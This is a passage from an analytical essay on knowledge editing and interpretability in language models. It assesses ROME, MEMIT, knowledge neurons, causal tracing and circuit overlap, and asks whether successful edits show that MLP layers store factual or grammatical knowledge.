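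Other versions of the test could avoid the conflict. One could change Canada's capital to Vancouver, which is not the capital of any country, and check whether the model now completes "Vancouver is the capital of" with "Canada". Another could keep Rome and measure whether the edit made Canada more likely, without requiring it to overtake Italy. ROME would probably still do badly, since the edit barely affects sentences without *Canada* in them, but the failure would then reflect only a lack of symmetry.

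### The reversal curse

Models also fail to reverse facts that they learn in ordinary training. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The models then failed to answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" The effect also appeared with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

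The reversal curse affects what models learn through changes to their weights. Berglund and colleagues also found that models can work out the reverse of a fact when it is in the prompt. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) got much better results on reversal by training models on text in both normal and reversed order. ROME, by contrast, fits the new value to a prompt in one direction, so there was little reason to expect the edit to work in the other direction.

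The reversal curse also suggests why an unedited model can connect Ottawa and Canada in both directions. Ordinary text contains sentences in both directions, and the model may have learned each separately. A ROME edit would then replace one association and leave the other unchanged, as appears to happen in the Canada example.

This weakens the symmetry test as evidence about editing. If an edited fact isn't knowledge because it fails to reverse, then neither are many facts that models learn from text, wherever in the model they are. One can accept that conclusion, but it would apply to language models in general rather than to MLP layers in particular. Whether such failures show that a model stores no knowledge depends on what one requires of knowledge.

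### Synonyms

The synonymy test has no conflict with Italy, so its failures are harder to excuse. But the test isn't entirely fair to ROME, because its prompt, "Anaxagoras is a", has exactly the form that ROME tries to hold steady in its second step. ROME penalizes changes to what the model predicts after those words, while the test counts the edit as a failure if the predicted occupation stays the same. A prompt such as "By profession, Anaxagoras was a" would have better shown how far the edit reached.

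When ROME edits a person's field, it can sometimes change his occupation too. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the edited model wrote that he collaborated with "a fellow physician" and that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A value that only promoted the word *medicine* would not explain these phrases, since neither contains it.

Niu and colleagues give another example, in which the synonym replaces the subject. They edited GPT-2 XL to complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". When they replaced "toothache" with "tooth pain" or "odontalgia", the model still completed the sentence with "dentist". Locality can't justify this, because a toothache and tooth pain are the same complaint. The key again explains the result. ROME read it at the last token of "toothache", but "tooth pain" ends in a different word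 and evidently produces different activations.

This is a better example of brittleness than the authors and pilots, because it shows an edit attached to the wording instead of the meaning, but it is only one example. The 568 items in the synonymy test keep the person's name and change only the answer and the rest of the prompt, so the edit still applies whenever the model reads the name. That probably explains part of why synonymy scores were about twice as high as symmetry scores.

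### Edits and negation

In a later paper, *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models handle the word *not* correctly. Neither the reversal curse nor locality could explain a failure on this test. In one example, the edit changes the answer to "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" from French to English. The edited model should then avoid "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The researchers also trained the edit on the negated sentence and tested it on the positive one.

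Liu and colleagues tried nine methods on two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The nine don't include ROME, but they do include AlphaEdit and MEMIT, ROME's successor for editing many facts at once, and all of them, like ROME, attach a new value to the subject's last token. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives the share of cases in which Llama-3 produced exactly the edited answer, as a range over the nine methods. High numbers in the last two columns are bad.

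| Dataset | Edit with *is*, test with *is* | Edit with *is*, test with *is not* | Edit with *is not*, test with *is* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (multi-edit version) | 95.6–98.4% | 66.9–76.7% | 75.6–86.4% |
| ZsRE | 93.6–96.4% | 83.0–88.6% | 81.9–91.9% |
| MQuAKE | 77.9–96.7% | 52.4–64.9% | 67.3–81.8% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 65.1–78.3% | 4.2–8.2% | 34.2–55.8% |

On the first three datasets, adding *not* to the question made a fairly small difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits mostly link the subject directly to the new answer and make little use of the words between them. They compare this to adversarial attacks on image classifiers, where a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes the classifier label it a gibbon.

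Their claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong, however. On Wiki-CounterFact, the edited Llama-3 models gave the new answer after *is not* in fewer than one in twelve cases, and the Qwen models in at most 14.8%. By a looser measure, which counts every case where the new answer is more likely than the old one, the Llama-3 rate was between 76.2% and 81.2%. So after *is not*, the new answer was often more likely than the old one without being the word the model chose.

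The negation results also have no baseline. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the unedited models complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If the models often do, the problem comes partly from how they complete negated sentences, and the edited fact behaves like the fact it replaced. Measuring what editing adds to the problem would require comparing this rate with the corresponding rate after editing.

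The result again follows partly from word order. *Darrieux* comes before both *is* and *is not*, so the edited layers give the same output at her name in either case. The model has to account for *not* afterwards, in later positions and layers. Whether it can do so depends on what the new value contains. A value that represents English as Darrieux's language would let *not* have its usual effect, but one that mainly promotes the token *English* would not. These methods select a value that produces the new answer, and either kind can do that.

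In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the edited models whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. The edited Qwen models accepted only 27.0% to 37.3% of the new CounterFact statements. The Llama-3 models accepted 46.1% to 76.5%, although they gave the new answer directly in over 95% of cases. Liu and colleagues present both results as failures, but the Llama-3 result is partly encouraging. They excluded statements that a model had called true both before and after the edit, so every success is a change from *false* to *true*. A value that only promoted *English* could not easily cause that change, since the model has to answer *true* rather than *English*. But 2,000 edits might also have made the models more likely to call any statement true, and ruling this out would require a comparison with false statements about unrelated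 subjects.

### Can edited models use the new fact?

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) respond to this kind of pessimism in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, arguing that researchers have tested edits in the wrong setting. Most tests give the model an unfinished sentence and check the next few tokens. Ye and colleagues asked chat models questions as a user would and let them answer at length. The questions combined the edited fact with a second fact, much as the portability test does, and another language model scored the answers for factuality from 0 to 100. Human ratings largely agreed with these scores.

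| Model | Factuality, unedited | Factuality after ROME | Factuality after MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The unedited models score low because the questions assume the edited fact. The averages after editing combine many complete successes with many complete failures. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of the answers got the top mark and 24.2% got the lowest. So although this editing method failed many of the earlier tests, it can supply a fact that a capable model then uses.

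In 81.3% of its correct answers, the edited Qwen model reasoned step by step, first stating the edited fact and then combining it with the second fact. In these cases, the edit only has to produce the right words at the first step, and the model can then use them like any other text in its context. This is compatible with the view that ROME installs a pattern of token expression, as long as a model can reason from the tokens it expresses. Some correct answers had no written steps, and these are harder to explain that way.

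Ye and colleagues also give the best available figures on the pattern in the authors-and-pilots example. They asked edited models about other properties of the same subject, which is like changing Canada's capital to Rome and then asking for Canada's largest city. After ROME edits, the inserted answer was more likely than the correct one in 57.4% of these cases for Llama, 50.9% for Mistral and 67.3% for Qwen, compared with 2.2% to 6.3% before editing. When they asked about the edited property of a different subject, the rates were only 15.5% to 19.4%, slightly above the 10.4% to 16.2% before editing.

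So ROME edits mostly affect only their subject, as the pilots suggested, but they also change too many other facts about it. This is better evidence for Niu and colleagues' reading than the agreement example, because locality matches common sense here. A change to Canada's capital should not affect the country's other properties. These unwanted changes are consistent with how ROME chooses its key, which identifies the subject but not the relation.

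Some of this spread comes from engineering choices. MEMIT usually takes very large steps when searching for the new value, and Ye and colleagues found that these steps push the layer's output far outside its normal range. When they reduced the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 and changed nothing else, the edits spread less than those of standard MEMIT. This version also beat MEMIT-LTI, which was designed to prevent such spread and was one of the nine methods that failed the negation tests. The failure of one editing method can therefore be a poor guide to what editing an MLP layer could achieve.

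Their main experiments test questions that combine facts, but not negation or reversal. Chat models may well handle negation better when they can state the fact before considering the question. This is less likely to help with reversal, because a question about Rome gives the model no reason to mention Canada, and the edit has almost no effect until it does so.

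## Do grammar and factual recall run on the same mechanism?

Both the neuron search and ROME work on grammatical agreement as well as on facts. Niu and colleagues suggest that language models may handle grammar and facts through "the same underlying mechanism". On this view, a model places the Space Needle in Seattle rather than Rome in the same way that it chooses *is* rather than *are* after "the apple", and the distinction between formal and functional competence doesn't match any division inside the model.

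The suggestion that grammar and factual recall share a mechanism might mean only that both involve MLP neurons that activate and promote certain words. That is almost certainly true but not very informative, since every MLP layer works this way whatever the task. It might also mean that the same components produce both behaviours, so that damaging the ones used for agreement would also damage factual recall. That would be a substantial discovery, and showing it requires different evidence.

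### The top layers of BERT

Niu and colleagues give two reasons to think that grammar and factual recall share a mechanism. The first is that agreement and facts are localised to a similar degree, which holds for BERT but not for GPT-2. The second is that the neurons for both are in the same layers. Niu and colleagues plotted which layers contained the BERT neurons they had found for each BLiMP paradigm, and compared them with Dai and colleagues' results for facts. In both cases, the vast majority of the neurons were in the topmost layers.

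Niu and colleagues argue that determiner–noun agreement is purely syntactic, yet its neurons are in layers as high as those for facts. They present this as a refutation of an older view of BERT, which they attribute to two 2019 studies, by Jawahar and colleagues and by Tenney and colleagues. On that view, syntactic information is in lower layers than semantic information because syntax is more "shallow". Niu and colleagues conclude that layers don't separate the two kinds of information, as Niu, Lu and Penn had already argued in 2022.

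The results don't really conflict with the older view, though, because information can be present in one layer and affect the output in another. BERT could encode in a low layer that *horses* is plural, then use this in a high layer to predict *those*. The search scores neurons only at the blank, so it would find only the ones involved in that prediction.

The GPT-2 neurons that Niu and colleagues list suggest that the layer where a grammatical rule is handled depends heavily on the prompt. When the noun comes straight after the determiner, as in "Phillip was lifting this ___", 25 of the 48 entries on their lists are neurons in layer 0, the first layer. When an adjective comes in between, as in "Tracy praises those lucky ___", only 3 of 48 are, though the rule is the same. A likely reason is that, without an adjective, GPT-2 usually predicts the noun at the determiner itself, so the first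 MLP layer can respond directly to the word *this*. With an adjective, attention has to carry over whether the determiner is singular or plural. The counts are only rough evidence, because some neurons are on several lists and Niu and colleagues chose the neurons partly by hand.

BERT's blank contains no information of its own. Attention has to bring in *horses* or *Canada* from elsewhere in the sentence before any neuron at the blank can use it. This alone would cause the neurons for both grammar and facts to be in higher layers.

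Even without this explanation, sharing a layer would be weak evidence of sharing a mechanism, because each layer of BERT has thousands of neurons. The two number neurons and the two that Dai and colleagues linked to Dublin being the capital of Ireland are all in layers 9 and 10, but they are four different neurons. Niu and colleagues do not report how many neurons appear in both their grammar lists and the lists for facts.

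Finding neurons for both grammar and facts with the same search is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the search's relative cut-off yields neurons for nearly any prompt. ROME's success on both is similarly weak evidence, because its procedure is the same whether the new word is a city or a verb.

### How causal tracing works

A better way to compare mechanisms is to follow the information through the model. Meng and colleagues did this for facts with a method called causal tracing, and Niu and colleagues repeated it for agreement in GPT-2 XL with the same settings. For each prompt, the method uses three kinds of run:

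1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is located in the city of", and the researchers record all its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors that represent the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably give a wrong answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one of the recorded states, at a chosen token and layer, and let the model continue from there.

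The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability of the right answer that it recovers:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.90 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.60 after restoring one state. That state has an indirect effect of 0.50. Repeating the restoration for every token and layer gives a map of where the model carries the information that the noise destroyed. Researchers can draw separate maps for MLP and attention layers and average the maps over many prompts.

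### Tracing agreement in GPT-2 XL

For facts, Niu and colleagues reproduced the average pattern that Meng and colleagues reported, with an early MLP site at the subject and a late attention site towards the end of the prompt. But they also noticed a weaker MLP effect at the late site.

The determiner–noun agreement test used sentences with an adjective, such as "Tracy praises those lucky guys", so that a word would separate the determiner from the predicted noun, as words separate the subject from the predicted answer in a factual prompt. These sentences did not show the division between an early MLP site and a late attention site. For subject–verb agreement, the division was less clear than for facts, and the order was reversed. The attention effects were strongest at around layer 25 of the model's 48, and the MLP effects at layers 30 to 35.

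This seems to count against Niu and colleagues' suggestion. If factual recall goes through middle MLP layers and then attention, while verb choice depends on attention and then later MLP layers, the two take different routes through the model. Niu and colleagues reply that many individual traces for facts also lack the two separate sites, so the difference does not divide facts from grammar. They cite an example from Meng and colleagues' own paper in which MLP layers matter at both sites. They take the weak late MLP effect in the averages as a sign that this example is not a negligible anomaly.

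Niu and colleagues are probably right that factual recall varies more than a simple two-step account allows, but it doesn't follow that facts and agreement behave alike. They don't count how many factual traces lack the separation, and the averages for facts and for agreement still differ. A better test would compare the range of individual traces for facts with the range for agreement and measure how far they overlap.

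The averages might also differ for other reasons, some of them compatible with similar mechanisms. A subject like "The Space Needle" consists of several tokens, which the model has to combine before it can connect them with a city, whereas *those* is a single, very common token. The model also has to supply "Seattle" from its weights, while the subject of a sentence already determines whether the verb should be plural. But the model still has to have learned that *mice* is plural. It may retrieve that information in the first layers, as Yao, Boguraev and colleagues suspected of Pythia-1b, well before the middle layers that matter for facts. Agreement could therefore use a lookup that differs from factual recall mainly in happening in earlier layers.

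The noise also makes the agreement traces hard to interpret. It destroys all the model's information about the subject, including that it is a noun. Restoring a state might then raise the probability of *are* by making verbs in general more likely, without recovering the plural. Replacing *keys* with *key* would be a cleaner test, since it changes only the subject's number.

### Circuits for ten tasks

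Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle used replacements of this kind in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (*Computational Linguistics*, March 2026). They compared the circuits behind five formal and five functional tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

| Type | Task | Example, with the expected answer in italics |
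|---|---|---|
| Formal | Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet *are* |
| Formal | Gendered pronouns | Maria said that *she* |
| Formal | Negative polarity (*never* or *ever*) | The customer that the managers liked has *never* |
| Formal | Word categories | Roses are a type of *flower* |
| Formal | Plurals of invented words | First, there was one trult. Now there are two *trults* |
| Functional | Indirect objects | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to *Mary* |
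| Functional | Tracking objects in boxes | The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the *apple* |
| Functional | Colours of objects | I see an orange textbook, a red puzzle … What color is the textbook? *Orange* |
| Functional | Later years | The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18*43* (or any later year) |
| Functional | Capitals | France, whose capital, *Paris* |

The models were also tested on the capitals task in reverse, naming the country given its capital. Their accuracy was 92% to 98% on subject–verb agreement and 93% to 97% on naming a country's capital, the two tasks that matter most here.

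A circuit is a small part of a model that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna and colleagues treated each model as a network whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge is one node's contribution to the input of a later node. To find a task's circuit, they used 500 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". In the capitals task, the corrupted prompt names a different country.

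They estimated the importance of every edge with a relative of the integrated gradients used in the neuron search, taking gradients at several points between the clean and the corrupted prompt. Then they kept the most important edges and let all the others carry activations from the corrupted prompt. They scored the result by its faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

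Here *m* is the full model's performance on the clean prompt, $m_\varnothing$ is its performance on the corrupted prompt, and $m_C$ is its performance when only the circuit's edges carry clean activations. For agreement, performance is the probability of verbs that match the original subject minus the probability of verbs that don't. For example, if this difference is 0.8 on the clean prompt, with *keys*, and −0.8 on the corrupted prompt, with *key*, a circuit that brings it to 0.56 has a faithfulness of 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. For subject–verb agreement, this set contained 0.71% of a model's edges on average.

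This is a stronger test than zeroing a few neurons and finding that performance drops. The circuit has to do the task almost on its own while the rest of the model receives misleading information. The replacement activations also come from real sentences, so they are less likely than zeros to cause unrelated damage.

### How much do the circuits overlap?

Hanna and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also measured how faithful each task's circuit was on the other tasks. The table gives the medians.

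| Pair of tasks | Edge overlap | Faithfulness on the other task's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal and one functional task | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

An overlap of 0.11 is higher than it may seem, since two random sets that each contained 1% of a model's edges would score about 0.005. Two circuits of the same size share about a fifth of their edges at 0.11 and about a quarter at 0.15. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital are almost the same task, yet their circuits score only 0.43, which means they share about 60% of their edges.

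By this measure, formal tasks overlap only slightly more with each other than with functional tasks. Grouping the tasks by their patterns of overlap didn't separate the two types either. Agreement was grouped with negative polarity and the plurals of invented words, but the next task to join them was about later years, a form of numerical reasoning. The word-category task, which Hanna and colleagues class as formal, joined the functional tasks about people and objects. One could just as easily call "Roses are a type of flower" a fact about the world, so the boundary between formal and functional tasks is uncertain here.

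Hanna and colleagues show the scores for individual pairs as colours on heat maps, so there is no exact published figure for subject–verb agreement and capitals. They do say that most of the other circuits contain much of the agreement circuit. This is partly because the agreement circuit is small, and a large circuit is likely to include many of a small one's edges. The capitals circuit is also small, so size should inflate its coverage of the agreement circuit less.

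### Running one task on another's circuit

The faithfulness scores separate the two types of task more clearly than overlap does. Grouping the tasks by which circuits could perform them put all five formal tasks in one cluster, four functional tasks in another, and the two versions of the capitals task in a third. By this measure, agreement is more like other grammar tasks than like recalling capitals.

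The separation became clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with different units. They built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP layers, then from single coordinates of those components' outputs. (They call these coordinates neurons, but the term means something different in the knowledge-neuron thesis.) Both times, tasks ran better on the circuits for other tasks of the same type, formal or functional, than on circuits for the other type. With whole heads and layers, the circuits for agreement and negative polarity performed each other's tasks relatively well, along with the pronoun task and the plurals of invented words.

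Hanna and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a valid measure of similarity because it accounts for how much each edge matters. Overlap treats all edges alike, so two circuits could share a few vital edges and still score low. The argument is reasonable, and together with the clusters it counts against Niu and colleagues' idea that there may be no dividing line between the two kinds of competence.

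However, the scores are very low even among formal tasks. In the invented agreement example, a faithfulness of 0.11 would move the difference between the verbs from −0.8 to only −0.62, so the model would still strongly prefer the wrong verb. The typical grammar circuit performs very poorly on another grammar task, only slightly better than the typical circuit for a functional task. Two of the five formal tasks, agreement and the plurals of invented words, also depend on grammatical number, which may account for some of the similarity within the group. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different types of agreement share many units, but Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks are more varied.

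In the circuit results, each task seems to have a largely separate circuit, with closer links between tasks that need similar information. This doesn't fit the view that one mechanism handles everything, or the view that grammar has one mechanism and facts have another.

### MLP layers in every circuit

Agreement and factual recall overlap mostly in the MLP layers. Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included all of a model's MLP layers, and that the vast majority of the edges common to all tasks involved them. These edges ran through the whole depth of the model. They call this an "MLP backbone" and suggest that it accounts for most of the overlap between tasks.

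Their figures make that last step doubtful. When they excluded the shared network, the circuits shrank by at least half, but the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. They must have excluded more than the edges common to every circuit, because the circuit for the colours task contains 3.00% of a model's edges on average, and half of that is about twice the size of the entire agreement circuit. Perhaps they left out every edge attached to an MLP layer. If so, the remaining connections, mainly between attention heads, overlap about as much as the full circuits do.

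Two further tasks suggest that much of the overlap is not specific to facts. In Llama-3, Hanna and colleagues found circuits for simple arithmetic ("25 + 3 =") and for repeating the last of four random tokens. These circuits overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average, close to the median of 0.11 between formal and functional tasks. The comparison is rough because the first figure is an average from one model and the second is a median across five. Still, a typical grammar task seems to share little more with a functional task posed in ordinary language than with arithmetic or copying random tokens.

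A node in these circuits is a whole MLP layer, with more than 14,000 neurons in Llama-3 8B. Agreement and factual recall could therefore depend on the same layer, or on the same edge between two layers, but use different neurons. The overlap between their circuits may overstate how much of their mechanism the two share.

The most direct test for the knowledge-neuron thesis would use the neurons themselves. One could suppress BERT's neuron 1094 in layer 9 and measure whether BERT gets worse at naming capitals, then suppress the neurons for a set of capitals and measure whether it still prefers *those horses* to *that horses*. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers would provide a baseline. Niu and colleagues ran the search on both grammar and facts, so they had the neurons for both tests, but they report only how suppressing number neurons affects grammar. If the low scores between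 circuits are a good guide, suppressing either set should harm the other task little more than suppressing random neurons would.

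## Does the grammar result undermine the inference from editing to stored knowledge?

Niu and colleagues' main argument is about what a successful edit shows. If the same methods can change a model's grammar and its facts, a defender of the knowledge-neuron thesis has to explain why an edit reveals stored knowledge when it changes the capital city a model names but not when it changes the determiner it uses. Agreement and factual recall may well rely on largely separate parts of a model, but that wouldn't defeat this argument.

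### The argument in premises

Niu and colleagues don't set out their argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. If changing a small part of an MLP layer changes the model's answer in the intended way, that part stores the knowledge behind the answer.
2. Changing small parts of MLP layers affects agreement in the same way as it affects factual answers.
3. So, by (1) and (2), those parts store knowledge of agreement.
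4. But what they hold about agreement is only a set of token expression patterns, which fall short of knowledge.
5. So (1) is false, and a successful edit is not a reliable sign of stored knowledge.

The reasoning is valid, but it shows only that successful editing is poor evidence of stored knowledge. A medical test that comes back positive for healthy people is a bad test, but that doesn't show that nobody has the disease. Niu and colleagues also conclude that MLP layers do not store knowledge at all. That conclusion requires evidence about facts themselves, for which they rely on the failures of symmetry and synonymy.

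Researchers do reason as the first premise describes. Meng and colleagues took the success of ROME edits as confirmation that middle MLP layers store facts. More recently, *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) inferred that models often store related facts close together, because its method worked about as well when it used only 200 facts, around a quarter of the dataset, to choose which weights to edit. But the same result would appear if editing those weights were an effective way to change answers, wherever the model stores the facts.

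A defender could challenge the second premise, since the published evidence for ROME on agreement is a single edit. This objection would probably not last long, because nothing about ROME suggests that it would fail on verbs. The more serious replies concern what counts as knowledge.

### Grammar as a kind of knowledge

Linguists often describe a speaker's command of grammar as knowledge. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Noam Chomsky treats this knowledge as mostly tacit, so speakers can have it without being able to state the rules. Niu and colleagues themselves quote Mahowald and colleagues' definition of formal competence as "knowledge of linguistic rules and patterns". The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024) also defines knowledge broadly, to include familiarity and understanding as well as awareness of facts.

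A defender of the knowledge-neuron thesis can therefore accept that BERT's plural neuron stores some of the model's knowledge of English. The argument then contains no contradiction, and the thesis covers grammar as well as facts.

To rebut this reply, Niu and colleagues need evidence beyond the editability of grammar that the neurons hold something less than knowledge. Their evidence is that suppressing the neurons also shifted the model's predictions for words like *scattered* and *sole*, which the agreement rule does not restrict. Their argument therefore depends mainly on the observation about shallow cues, although differences in meaning might explain some of the shifts.

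Grammar is still a good place to look for shallow cues, because linguists can list the words that an agreement rule covers, so a shift in *scattered* is easy to recognise as a departure from the rule. There is no such list for facts, so if suppressing the neurons for Ottawa also made *Toronto* less likely, it would be hard to say whether the neurons held a shallow association or reasonable information about Canadian cities.

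Defenders of the knowledge-neuron thesis also weaken it if they accept grammar as knowledge. If any reliable behaviour counts as knowledge once an edit can shift it, then the tendency to write "while" after "they waited for a" is knowledge too. Saying that a neuron stores knowledge would then mean little more than saying that it affects the output.

### Associations instead of knowledge

A defender of the thesis can also claim only that ROME edits change associations. On this view, one edit links *Canada* to *Rome* and another links *authors* to *is*, but neither link need be called knowledge. Meng and colleagues' title uses the phrase "factual associations" rather than "knowledge". An earlier version seems to have used the stronger word, because Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, cite the same paper as *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*.

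This avoids the contradiction but brings the thesis close to Niu and colleagues' view, because an association between a subject and the next word is nearly a token expression pattern. The remaining disagreement is about what the association links. If it links Canada to the city of Rome, an edit should also affect other questions about Canada's capital. If it links the word *Canada* to the token *Rome*, the edit should have an effect only where that token could come next.

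Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, weaken the thesis differently, by proposing that some facts have no fixed set of neurons and that the neurons involved depend on the query. This is easier to defend than the claim that each fact is stored in its own few neurons. But one would also expect the set of neurons to change with the wording of a question if MLP layers hold patterns of expression.

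Both versions still include the claim that the association is located in the part of the model that the edit changes. The grammar result is little evidence for or against this claim. Agreement could be editable through neuron 1094 of layer 9 because BERT keeps the association between plural nouns and *those* in that neuron.

### As editable as facts, but not very editable

Niu and colleagues make two claims that seem to conflict. They argue that agreement is a counterexample to the first premise because it is as editable as facts. But they also argue that edits are too weak to support the thesis because they rarely change the model's answer. If the edits to agreement fail, they can't be a counterexample to a premise about successful edits.

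The two claims are compatible if each uses a different standard of success:

| Standard of success | Facts | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The expected probabilities shift | Yes, with knowledge neurons | Yes, with number neurons |
| The model's answer changes | 1.66–47.86% with knowledge neurons in larger models; nearly always with ROME | 2.0–5.2% with number neurons; yes in the one published ROME edit |
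| The change extends to related prompts | Sometimes, with ROME | To another sentence about the authors, but not to the pilots |

If shifting an answer's probability is enough for an edit to count as successful, edits succeed on both facts and agreement, and agreement is a counterexample to the inference from editing to stored knowledge. If the edit has to change the answer, editing knowledge neurons mostly fails on both, and the thesis loses much of its support from those edits. Either standard is a problem for Dai and colleagues' version of the thesis, but under the second, the low success rates for facts already show this, and the grammar result adds nothing.

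This dilemma does not apply to ROME, which changes factual answers almost every time. Niu and colleagues can therefore object to ROME only by requiring that edits extend to related prompts. Their comparison with grammar is weakest here, because it depends on one edited verb, and ROME's narrow effect on that verb follows from how it chooses its key.

Failed edits are also weak evidence against storage. A fact could be stored in a layer that a particular method is too crude to change, so a low success rate for edits removes a reason to believe the fact is stored there but gives little reason to deny it.

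### How much does an edit support storage?

The first premise treats editing as an all-or-nothing test, but evidence usually comes in degrees. A successful edit supports storage only to the extent that it is more likely if the edited part stores the knowledge than if it doesn't. Let *S* stand for storage in the edited part and *E* for a successful edit. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

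The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that a certain layer stores Canada's capital, and then an edit to that layer succeeds. All the probabilities in this example are invented:

| Invented example | Edit succeeds if stored | Edit succeeds if not stored | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in storage after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
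| Before the grammar result | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 90% |
| After accepting it fully | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| After accepting it with 50% confidence | 0.90 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 72% |

The grammar result changes only the third-from-last number in each row, the probability that an edit succeeds without stored knowledge. If agreement isn't stored knowledge but edits can still change it, such successes are more common than one might have thought, and a successful edit to a fact is weaker evidence that the fact is stored. In the example, a successful edit still raises confidence in storage from 50% to 60%. It would provide no evidence only if edits succeeded equally often with and without storage.

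How far the number should move depends on whether agreement is a case without storage. Someone who thinks that MLP layers store knowledge of grammar has learned only that edits succeed when something is stored, and can keep the original 0.10. Someone who is undecided can average 0.60 and 0.10 to get the 0.35 in the last row, assuming that their view of agreement is independent of whether the layer stores Canada's capital. The reply that grammar is knowledge therefore limits how much the grammar result can weaken the evidence.

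Better estimates would come from cases where the place of storage is not in dispute. For the case with storage, *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) provides a model with a built-in addressable memory. On the facts that the paper uses to compare models, successful edits to this memory carried over to questions that combine two facts in 78% to 92% of cases. For the case without storage, one can try to change the same fact by editing somewhere else in the model.

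### The same facts in different layers

The grammar test keeps the method the same and changes the behaviour. Hase and colleagues instead kept the behaviour the same and changed the location. They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly, and used ROME to install a false answer to each at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved:

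$$\text{score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.92 scores 0.72/0.80, or 90%. ROME's average score was 99% at its default layer and above 96% at all the other layers tested except the last.

Edit scores were compared with causal tracing results for the same facts. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best in layers with a strong tracing effect for that fact. However, the correlation between edit score and tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13) at ROME's default layer and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

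Installing a false answer might be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues also tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, restoring the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject, and forcing the right answer despite the noise. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variance than the choice of layer did. The relationship was clearest when the model had to give the right answer despite the noise, which is the task most like tracing.

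The variance figures for ROME need some care because its scores are so close to 100% in most layers that there is little variation for tracing to explain. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the poor results in the last layer. The wider comparison is more convincing because the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left more room for tracing to help, but tracing still added very little.

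The high scores in nearly every layer matter more to the inference from editing to storage than the correlations do. As a rough illustration, suppose an edit succeeds 99% of the time in a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time in one that doesn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.03, so a successful edit raises one's confidence that the layer stores the fact from 50% to only 51%.

The argument from the lack of correlation depends on causal tracing finding the right layers, which a defender might question. But edits can't identify the right layers instead, because they succeed at almost every layer.

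The model might also store each fact in several layers. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This would explain why edits work in so many places, but it doesn't justify the inference. If several layers promote "Ottawa" and changing one of them makes the model answer "Rome", the new signal must have outweighed the others, which it could do whether or not the edited layer had stored the fact.

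These experiments changed whole matrices, not single neurons. Dai and colleagues did compare locations at the level of neurons. Editing the neurons their search had found sometimes installed a new answer, but editing random neurons never did. Comparisons of this kind can mislead, even though this one seems to show that location matters.

### Random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, give an example in which chosen locations look special until one improves the edits. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

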